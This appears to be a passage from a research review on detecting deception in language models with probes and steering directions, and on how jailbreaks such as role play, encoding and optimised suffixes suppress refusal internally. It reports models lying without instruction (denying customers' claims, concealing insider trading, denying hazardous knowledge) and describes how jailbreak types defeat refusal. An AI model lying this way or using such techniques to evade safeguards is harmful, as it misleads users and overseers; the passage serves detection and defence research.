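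Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the standard example in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They then trained a logistic probe to identify, from the activations over the reply, which instruction the model had received. They left the last five tokens out of training, which cut a reply to a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", so the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. The probe detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests, with AUROCs above 0.96, but it also flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest replies.

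The false alarms point to a weakness in how the probe is trained. The training data labels an example "dishonest" when the prompt asked for dishonesty. A probe can therefore separate the examples perfectly by detecting the request or the role-play, either of which might be absent when a model lies without being asked. Those uninstructed lies matter most to someone monitoring a deployed model.

Models also behave differently when they lie under instruction and when they lie without it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that first checks whether a customer-service model knows what a customer is owed. Across 18 models, the models lied in about 24% to 25% of cases when given a business reason to deny the claim, and in about 69% when explicitly instructed to deny it. With a distrustful customer, the rate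 rose from 9% to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 53% to 86% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models used invented policies, omission and coercion less in their uninstructed lies. The instructed prompts also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not account for these differences. Still, if models tell different lies without instruction, a direction could fail to transfer because the lies differ, not because the instruction is missing.

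### Both kinds of lie in one model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In every scenario, the system prompt states a fact and the user asks about it. In one instructed scenario, the model runs a delivery fleet, a supposedly autonomous delivery needed manual help, and the model is told to answer deceptively. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting it will bring heavy fines, but the model is not told to lie. Luikham separated fabrication, which asserts something false, from omission, which leaves out relevant truths.

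When Luikham averaged activations over the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions at layer 35 had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against a random baseline of 0.011. Each setting had its own honest replies as controls, so a shared control set can't explain the similarity. The shared component accounts for 27% of each direction's squared length for fabrication and 19% for omission. Some of the similarity may reflect the text of the replies, though, since a lie in either setting conceals or contradicts a fact stated in the prompt.

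At the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. The instructed prompts already differ there, because one contains an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to deceive. The spontaneous prompts contain no such difference, and a probe trained on them at that position was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.604.

Probes trained in one setting transferred well to the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies.

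| Probe trained on | Tested on replies that are | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed prompts (last token) | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes appear to transfer better from spontaneous to instructed lies than the other way round, partly because spontaneous lies are harder for any probe to detect. Compared with probes trained in the test setting, the transferred probes kept 98% of the balanced accuracy from spontaneous to instructed lies and 96% in the other direction, so most of the gap disappears. More of the gap remains in AUROC, where the figures are 99.9% and 94%. The instructed probe also depended more on the layer. In one run, at layers 20 and 25, its balanced accuracy on spontaneous lies was 0.500,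 while the spontaneous probe already reached 0.82 or more on instructed lies.

Luikham suggests that the probe trained on spontaneous lies generalises better because it learns the subtler traces such lies leave, or because noisier labels made it less likely to rely on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that its training data contained no instruction to lie that it could have detected instead.

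A probe that also had to classify the type of lie transferred poorly when it was trained on instructed replies and tested on spontaneous ones. It labelled most replies honest, correctly classifying 99.5% of honest replies but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. This could happen if spontaneous lies shift the model's activations in the same direction as instructed lies, but less. In that case, a new threshold would detect many of them.

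### Steering between the two settings

Luikham also added and subtracted the directions at layers 19 to 32. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication or omission. The table gives average scores for directions taken from the last prompt token and applied at a strength of 1, along with the range for six random directions.

| Prompts | Attempted change | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Random directions |
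|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Less fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Spontaneous | Less omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Spontaneous | More fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Spontaneous | More omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Told to lie | Less fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Told to lie | Less omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |
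| Told to be honest | More fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest | More omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |

Both directions worked in both settings. For fabrication, the instructed direction was stronger everywhere, even on spontaneous prompts. Luikham reports that this advantage is the opposite of the one for probes. For omission, the instructed direction was not generally stronger. The spontaneous direction did better on spontaneous prompts, and it was almost as good as the instructed direction at making replies deceptive when the model had been told to be honest.

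Spontaneous fabrication was so rare that an average is a poor measure of how well steering suppresses it. Luikham therefore looked only at scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. These percentages correspond to 28 and 25 out of 29. Many of these lies were easy to remove, since even random directions made 35% of the replies honest.

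The random directions are a weak control. They raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 4.8 to at most 5.3, while the deception directions raised it to between 7.3 and 9.1. Random directions strong enough to raise perplexity as much might have changed more replies, but they would very likely not have raised fabrication from 6 to 85.

The instructed and spontaneous directions steer best in both settings at the last prompt token, where they are almost perpendicular. Over the reply, where they are similar, they steer less well and damage the text more. Subtracting the spontaneous omission direction taken from replies even raised omission slightly, from 49.7 to 55.2. The cosines are from layer 35 and the steering is from earlier layers, which may explain part of the mismatch between similarity and steering. Luikham did not trace whether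 the two directions act through the same later components.

All of these results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote. A human rater agreed with the automatic judge on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels, so the large effects are probably real, but it is less certain that they hold for lies in ordinary use.

### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues asked more broadly whether one direction can separate truth from falsehood across very different kinds of statement. They used five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical, and truth within a fictional world. Probes trained on any one kind generalised well to the others.

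The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer for one preferred by a user who claims expertise. The honest examples use the same user biography and question, but the user prefers the model's original answer. In expectation-inverted lying, the model is first told to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count *true* statements as the lies.

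That label is debatable, but it makes the result informative. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank the expectation-inverted examples backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked only whether the model was breaking expectations would score near 1. A score near 0.5 fits neither. A probe trained on the inverted examples and tested on ordinary statements scored about 0.28, which suggests that it had partly learned to track literal truth, but with the sign reversed.

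A probe trained on all the datasets together performed about as well on each one as the best individual probe. This does not show that the lies share a component. If a model represented factual falsehoods along the axis (1, 0) and sycophantic lies along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) would detect both, even though the two axes share no component.

To find directions at both ends of the range, Ying and colleagues ran INLP in two stages:

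1. Train a probe on all domains together, project out its direction, and repeat. Each round gives another general direction, perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. With the general directions gone, run the same procedure on one domain at a time. The directions that still predict truth in that domain are specific to it.

In practice they also removed directions shared by only some domains before the second step. They took five directions from all domains, three from four kinds of truth, six from three kinds, and finally four from each domain alone. The first general direction classified every domain with at least 0.85 accuracy. Most specific directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

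Some directions also encode truth in several domains but not all. The researchers used LEACE to erase everything that linearly predicted one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own domain but transferred to only some of the others. Which transfers failed depended on what had been erased, so different groups of domains evidently share different directions.

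Steering with the general direction did not help. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to changing the odds by 5% to 7%. The sycophancy direction did more harm than the general one, so the general direction may do harm because sycophantic variation is mixed into it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might be just a blend of specific directions, as in the example above. But factual questions do not test whether a direction controls lying, so the general direction could still affect lying.

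The separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods also depends on chat training. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with more strongly regularised probes. The researchers propose that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the evidence is correlational, and chat training changes much else. The drop also means that two elicitation methods could appear to share a direction in a base model but not in the chat model built from it.

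### How the wording of the instruction changes the probe

When the labels come from instructions to be honest or dishonest, the wording of those instructions helps determine the direction a probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

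The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, not the content of a lie. But their design gives content little chance to matter, because the same statements appear under both instructions and the probe never receives their endings. The result also doesn't separate intent from phrasing. Sixteen of the instruction pairs each describe a different type of deception, such as white lies or forgery. Probes from two of these pairs may differ because the types differ or because the wording does, and finding out would require several paraphrases of each pair.

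Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies. A probe with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721, and picking the best of the 16 types for each dataset gave 0.797. The gain was largest for a dataset in which the prompt pressures the model to misstate facts it knows. On that dataset, a probe built from an instruction to give convenient answers scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the original.

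Choosing the best probe after seeing the results inflates the 0.797, but two further tests suggest that some of the matching is real. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On new examples written for each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 by chance. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the transferred probes missed.

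In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to downplay problems, and a customer asks about software faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe built from an instruction to tell overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the original probe flags honest replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it has the same problem with roles that Ying and colleagues designed their expectation-inverted examples to expose.

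The probes' scores fell into five clusters:

- evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97
- bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure (0.52 to 0.90)
- backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence (0.58 to 0.74)
- counterfeit evidence, which matched none of the others
- seven control instructions for behaviour such as joking and role-play (0.47 to 0.84)

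Natarajan and colleagues infer that the model has a few "deceptive intent" directions. But the Mahalanobis cosine measures the correlation between two probes' scores, so the clusters show which probes rank replies alike. Two probes might do this because both respond to fiction, or to some other feature that often accompanies lies. The separate control cluster makes jokes and role-play less likely explanations but doesn't rule out other features.

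### Changing the format and the length of the prompt

If a probe detects lying rather than a particular request to lie, it should still work when the request takes another form. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) uses two forms. In the role-play prompts, a false claim is true within a story and the model must stay in character. In the bluffing game, the model must make the user believe something false but invents the lie itself. *Rift* tests three small models from different families, whose activations have different dimensions and cannot be compared directly. The paper therefore describes each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which gives 48 comparable numbers in every model.

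Probes trained on one form and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model and 0.821 between models. When the form stayed the same, transfer between models averaged 0.933. Changing the form therefore makes the probes somewhat less accurate but preserves much of the signal.

Prompt length could produce some of this agreement, because the role-play prompts are longer than the honest ones. To test this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with neutral filler. Transfer between Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B stayed high, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 mini fell sharply, in one case from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranked almost every padded honest prompt as more deceptive than the lies, so in that model the filler affected the ranking more than anything the probe had learned about lying. Nyoma treats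 Phi-3 as unresolved. The padding test covered only transfer between models, not between formats.

Nyoma's other measure needs no labels. It takes the matrix of activations, with one row per token, and computes the share of its singular values $\sigma_i$ that lies outside the eight largest:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

This "residual rank" is high when a few directions cannot summarise the activations. Nyoma interprets a high rank as a sign that the model's knowledge conflicts with its answer. In Qwen 1.5B, the lie had the higher rank for all 20 facts, and still did after padding, although the average ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. But the padding repeated one short phrase, which probably adds less variety to the activations than the ordinary sentences in a role-play prompt. The bluffing game has a better control, a prompt of nearly equal length that asks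 the model to help a teammate. In that game, the lie had the higher rank in all 24 pairs in Qwen 7B and all 11 in Phi-3.

Even in that comparison, one prompt instructs the model to deceive and the other instructs it to help, so residual rank could reflect the instruction. Nyoma also looked for uninstructed lies, but Qwen gave in to social pressure alone on only one of 27 facts it knew.

Nyoma's steering result differed from Luikham's. Nyoma added a deception direction to Qwen 1.5B on eight questions and got only incoherent or uncertain text, never a plausible false answer. Nyoma required a specific false answer, while Luikham's judge scored any deception. Luikham also steered 14 layers at once in a far larger model, with a prompt that stated the fact to be concealed.

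### Lies that probes rank backwards

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on lies told for different reasons. It used Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models generate themselves, and added training examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

| Lie in the test set | One fifth of the way up | Two thirds of the way up |
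|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The probe did best on lies that a prompt explicitly requested and worst on denials of hazardous knowledge, where its AUROC was 0.13. Reversing the probe's sign would raise that to 0.87, so the probe did find a signal. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials under safety pressure in opposite ways.

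Refusal could also explain the reversal. In the last dataset, the lie is a denial that resembles a refusal, and the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge. A probe that had learned to treat cautious replies as honest would rank these examples backwards without detecting deception. The researchers say that lies in the harm-related datasets are probably entangled with refusal. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where the same kind of probe scored 0.35.

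No single type of lie was the best to train on for every test. At the greater depth, training on fabrication gave the best results on the instructed lies, and training on omission gave the best results on both hazardous datasets. A mixture of all three types was never the best. This does not necessarily contradict Ying and colleagues' success with joint training, because their training data included every situation they tested. Moustafa and colleagues mixed *types* of lie instead, and most of their test situations were new to the probe. They ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences between types may be noise.

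### Whether an incentive makes deception spontaneous

Luikham calls a lie spontaneous if no instruction asks for it, though the factory scenario still describes the negative consequences of telling the truth. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes what such a lie leaves unresolved. A later report about a secret choice does not prove that the model had already made it. Random sampling may produce a false answer even when the model prefers the true one. A model may also prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Even if it does prefer to mislead, the goal or strategy may have come from the prompt or the training data.

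Sampling affects how researchers label lies. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B an equipment log and asked simple counting questions. Where the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one sampled reply in five was false, including some where the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Luikham avoided this by always taking the most probable token. Natarajan and colleagues sampled the replies in their test data, so some of their "lies" may not have been the model's most probable answers.

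To test whether misleading someone matters, Shkolnikov used a scenario in which a trading agent has acted on an insider tip and a manager asks about it. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know about the tip. With negatively framed questions, the difference fell to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen. Luikham ran no comparable test. Every spontaneous scenario contained an incentive, so we cannot tell from the study whether the model lied because of it. KnownLieBench includes a version without the incentive.

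An incentive may also work partly by prompting the model to play a role. When Shkolnikov told the agent to maximise returns, concealment rose by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen if it protected the gains, and by 3 and 4 points if it would forfeit them. An agent pursuing the stated goal should have become more open in the second case. Concealment possibly rose there because the models associate profit-seeking traders with secrecy. The comparison was exploratory, because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. If the association is real, a direction from incentive scenarios could contain some of the same role-playing component as a direction from persona prompts.

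Shkolnikov's final experiment compared a prompt that gave only a goal and a reason to conceal with one that also supplied a tactic, attributing the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before they committed to an answer, the increases were 36 and 29 points. An incentive therefore differs from a supplied tactic in more than strength, which supports treating incentive-driven and instructed lies separately. However, the experiment measured output preferences and does not show that the internal basis differs.

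They also do not mean that a lie told under incentive originated in the model, since the prompt supplied the goal and training data may have supplied the strategy. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective to originate in a model. It is hard to see what experiment could, since everything a model does depends on its training and its input. Asking what the prompt supplies is more useful for comparing directions. Nyoma's role-play prompts supply the false claim, the bluffing game supplies the demand to deceive, and Luikham's factory scenario supplies only a reason to deceive. The hardest test of a direction built from instructions would use lies for which the prompt supplies none of these, but such lies are also the most difficult to collect.

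## Whether different jailbreaks act on the same representations

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Role-play jailbreaks give the model a character or scenario. Persuasion jailbreaks reword the request so that it sounds reasonable, and encoding jailbreaks disguise its wording, for example as code. Optimised suffixes are strings, often meaningless to people, that a search algorithm finds. These types of jailbreak have little in common as text, but if they have similar effects inside the model, a single defence might stop all of them.

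### One vector for each kind of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found evidence of a component shared across jailbreaks. They applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each kind that worked well enough, they took the difference in mean activations between the same requests with and without the jailbreak, measured at the end of the instruction in a middle layer.

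The cosines between these jailbreak vectors were all positive, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but this is almost no evidence of a common mechanism. Every vector subtracts the same plain requests, which alone could produce cosines of about 0.5.

The steering results are more informative. For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers took 20 successful prompts and subtracted each vector in turn, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. For each vector, the table shows the share of these jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over all kinds, including the kind the vector was derived from.

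| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% |

Even the vector from optimised suffixes, which differed for every request, stopped all the jailbreaks in the three models where the researchers could build it. Adding jailbreak vectors led the models to comply with 27% to 93% of plain harmful requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

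The shared baseline affects the steering too. Let $m_0$ be the average activation for plain requests and $m_j$ the average under jailbreak $j$. Leaving aside the rescaling, subtracting jailbreak $j$'s vector from prompts that use jailbreak $i$ moves their average to

$$m_i - (m_j - m_0) = m_0 + (m_i - m_j)$$

Subtracting any of these vectors therefore adds back $m_0$, the average activation for harmful requests that the model mostly refuses. This restores refusal as long as the two jailbreaks are alike in whatever part of the activation controls refusal, even if they differ elsewhere. The experiment therefore supports a common endpoint, but the jailbreaks could have reached it in different ways. A vector made by subtracting $m_0$ from the average for harmless requests would probably protect the models too, since subtracting that vector amounts to adding a refusal direction.

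A vector that made a model refuse everything would also score well on this test, so the effect on harmless requests matters too. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied jailbreaks that supply the opening of the model's reply. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding a harm direction at the best settings restored refusal of 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms.

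To explain the common component, Ball and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks weaken the model's perception of harm. They built a harmfulness vector from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, then measured its cosine similarity with activations at the end of the instruction. Jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most of the models, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B.

But the size of the drop did not correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded. One role-play jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time in Qwen with only a small drop, and the types of jailbreak with the largest drops were not the most successful. The researchers concluded that weakening the perception of harm may not be the only way to jailbreak a model. In the version published in 2026, Ball and colleagues still say only that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

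### Predicting which attempts succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, which they count as 10,800 attempts, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

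When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the unseen methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and only Ministral 8B stayed above 70%. They concluded that different methods exploit distinct, non-overlapping features of prompts, though they acknowledge that their probes could have missed a universal feature.

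Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If every jailbreak shifts the representation of every prompt in the same way, that shift is the same in successful and failed attempts, so a probe cannot use it to predict success.

Suppose plain requests have the activation (0, 0). Successful role-play attempts are at (4, 1) and failed ones at (4, −1), while for encoding attempts these positions are reversed. If each method succeeds half the time, both jailbreak vectors, measured as the mean difference from plain requests, are (4, 0) and have a cosine similarity of 1. But the direction from failure to success is (0, 2) for role play and (0, −2) for encoding, so a probe trained to predict success on one method would misclassify every attempt using the other.

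Different types of jailbreak could easily fail for different reasons. A role-play attempt may fail because the model refuses, while an encoding attempt may fail because the model decodes the request incorrectly. Kirch and colleagues counted both as failures, because their grader passed only coherent replies that fulfilled the request.

Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the design of the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe can therefore do well on familiar methods partly by detecting which method a prompt uses, which does not help with a new method. A threshold set on familiar methods may be wrong for a new one.

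The result counts against the simplest version of a shared mechanism, in which success depends only on how far a jailbreak lowers one refusal signal at the last prompt token. If that were true, a probe for success should have found the signal and transferred. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness measurements also count against this version. Jailbreaks may share a shift, but its size does not determine which attempts succeed.

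Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change activations on plain harmful requests. Interventions guided by a small neural network reduced compliance from 21% to 5%, while those guided by a linear probe reduced it to 15%. The researchers infer that the relevant features are nonlinear. But a linear probe is a poor choice for this comparison, because probe directions often steer less well than a difference in means even for the same concept. Probes trained on jailbreaks could also control the response to requests without one, so they must have captured something about compliance in general, in addition to any features of particular methods.

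### Recognising harm and refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model must both represent the request as harmful and act on that representation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a different direction for each step, at different token positions. The harmfulness direction is at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction is at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that close the user's turn.

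Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Accepted harmful requests were close to refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were close to accepted harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by the model's response, so accepted harmful requests were closer to accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to refused harmful ones.

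Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but the directions were taken at different token positions, which could explain much of the low similarity. Their steering test is better evidence that the two directions are distinct. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

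The first result is convincing. The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests, so if it only promoted refusal words, it should have made "No" more likely. The second result is weaker, because the refusal direction may make "No" more likely regardless of the model's judgement. It did so even for a harmful request, where the right answer was "Certainly". When a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as refusal, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal tokens.

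For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Part of the drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured may therefore have been a drop in refusal, because they took their harmfulness vector from a tag at the end of the instruction, a position that other work links to refusal. They were aware of this problem and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over all tokens. The drop remained but was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

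Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B. They focused on layer 27, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The directions largely coincide around layer 12, so measuring there could not have distinguished the signals.

- A role-play jailbreak left the harmfulness signal active and suppressed the refusal signal.
- A jailbreak that rewrites the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, but the refusal signal stayed active.
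- Hiding the request in code suppressed both.

The rewriting result is surprising because these jailbreaks succeeded even though the refusal signal was active before the reply began. If the measurement is right, all three attacks stop the model from refusing, but they don't leave it in the same internal state at the end of the prompt. The direction may partly explain this result. Chua and colleagues built it from blunt harmful requests and a separate set of ordinary chat prompts, which differ in much besides harmfulness. Rewriting a request could therefore move it away from the harmful set just by changing its style.

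The harmfulness signal returned during the reply for role-play and rewriting prompts, and partly for code prompts. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it. But they found the direction they used to measure the signal in replies by comparing harmful with harmless text, so it may reflect the reply's subject rather than recognition of harm. They also measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger.

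### Inside a role-play jailbreak

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used a better control. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same role-play prompt. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what the role play adds to both. Let $r$ be the average harmful-minus-harmless difference without role play and $\delta$ the same difference with it. The researchers measured

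$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong along its original direction as it was without the role play, and 0 means it has no component along that direction.

In late layers of three models, when role play had overturned a refusal, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, $\rho$ over the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests is evidently still present at the request tokens but mostly lost by the time the model starts to answer.

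The design guarantees part of this contrast. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so instructions placed after the request cannot affect the activations over the request, but they can affect those over the tokens that introduce the reply, which come last. The difference between overturned and retained refusals is therefore more informative than the difference between the two positions.

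The researchers also split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by an average of 12 points across four models. The scenario and the response instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present.

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the components responsible for these effects in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a prompt with both a scenario and response instructions, and replaced the outputs of selected components with those recorded when one of the two parts was missing. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those recorded without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56 points (95% interval 50 to 63). For the response instructions, the most effective single replacement was the MLP in layer 10, which reduced compliance by 33 points. Replacing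 the outputs of three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 30 points. Replacing those of random groups of heads did not have these effects.

So two parts of the same jailbreak act through different components, which makes it unlikely that a role-play jailbreak and an optimised suffix use identical ones. But these components explain only part of the jailbreak's effect. Inserting the scenario's head outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised compliance by only 21 points, and the equivalent test for the response instructions' heads raised it by 1 point. The researchers studied these components in only one model and one type of role-play prompt.

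They also did not isolate a signal specific to harm. Steering against the scenario's average effect made the models refuse harmless requests more often, by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Different routes to lost refusal

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven jailbreaks using the model components that contribute most directly to the first words of a reply. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head contributed most to words of refusal and another to affirmative words such as "Sure". The table gives the two heads' activations, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's average on harmless ones.

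| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested role play | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting inside a scenario | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Encoding | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompts (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

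He and colleagues describe a general pattern in which jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation. Each attack makes compliance more likely, but the attacks do not all work through the same head. The optimised suffix and the rewriting acted on the affirmation head and left the refusal head unchanged. The evolved prompts, which an algorithm produces by repeatedly modifying earlier ones, did nearly the reverse. Nested role play changed both heads.

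Two heads are a small part of the model, and other components could still change in the same way under all seven attacks. The pattern also depends on the model. Encoding reduced the refusal head's activation to 0.48 in Llama 2 7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B, which comes from the same family and has its refusal head in the same place.

If attacks act on different representations, one defence should not stop them all equally well. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together. The table gives the success rates of four attacks before and after this training, and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples of refusals and harmless replies.

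| Attack | Before | Coupled signals | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 66% | 1% | 4% |
| Rewriting | 47% | 6% | 5% |
| Nested role play | 25% | 1% | 9% |
| Code obfuscation | 35% | 29% | 46% |

Code obfuscation resists both kinds of training more than the other jailbreaks do. Chua and colleagues attribute this to both signals being weak on these prompts, which leaves the coupling little to amplify. That explanation fits their measurements, but ordinary fine-tuning left the same gap without using the signals. The training examples may instead not have resembled code. Whatever the cause, a defence that works against persuasion, rewriting and role play can have almost no effect on encoding.

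### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

A prompt that jailbreaks one model often works on another, which suggests that the weakness comes from something the models share. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts.

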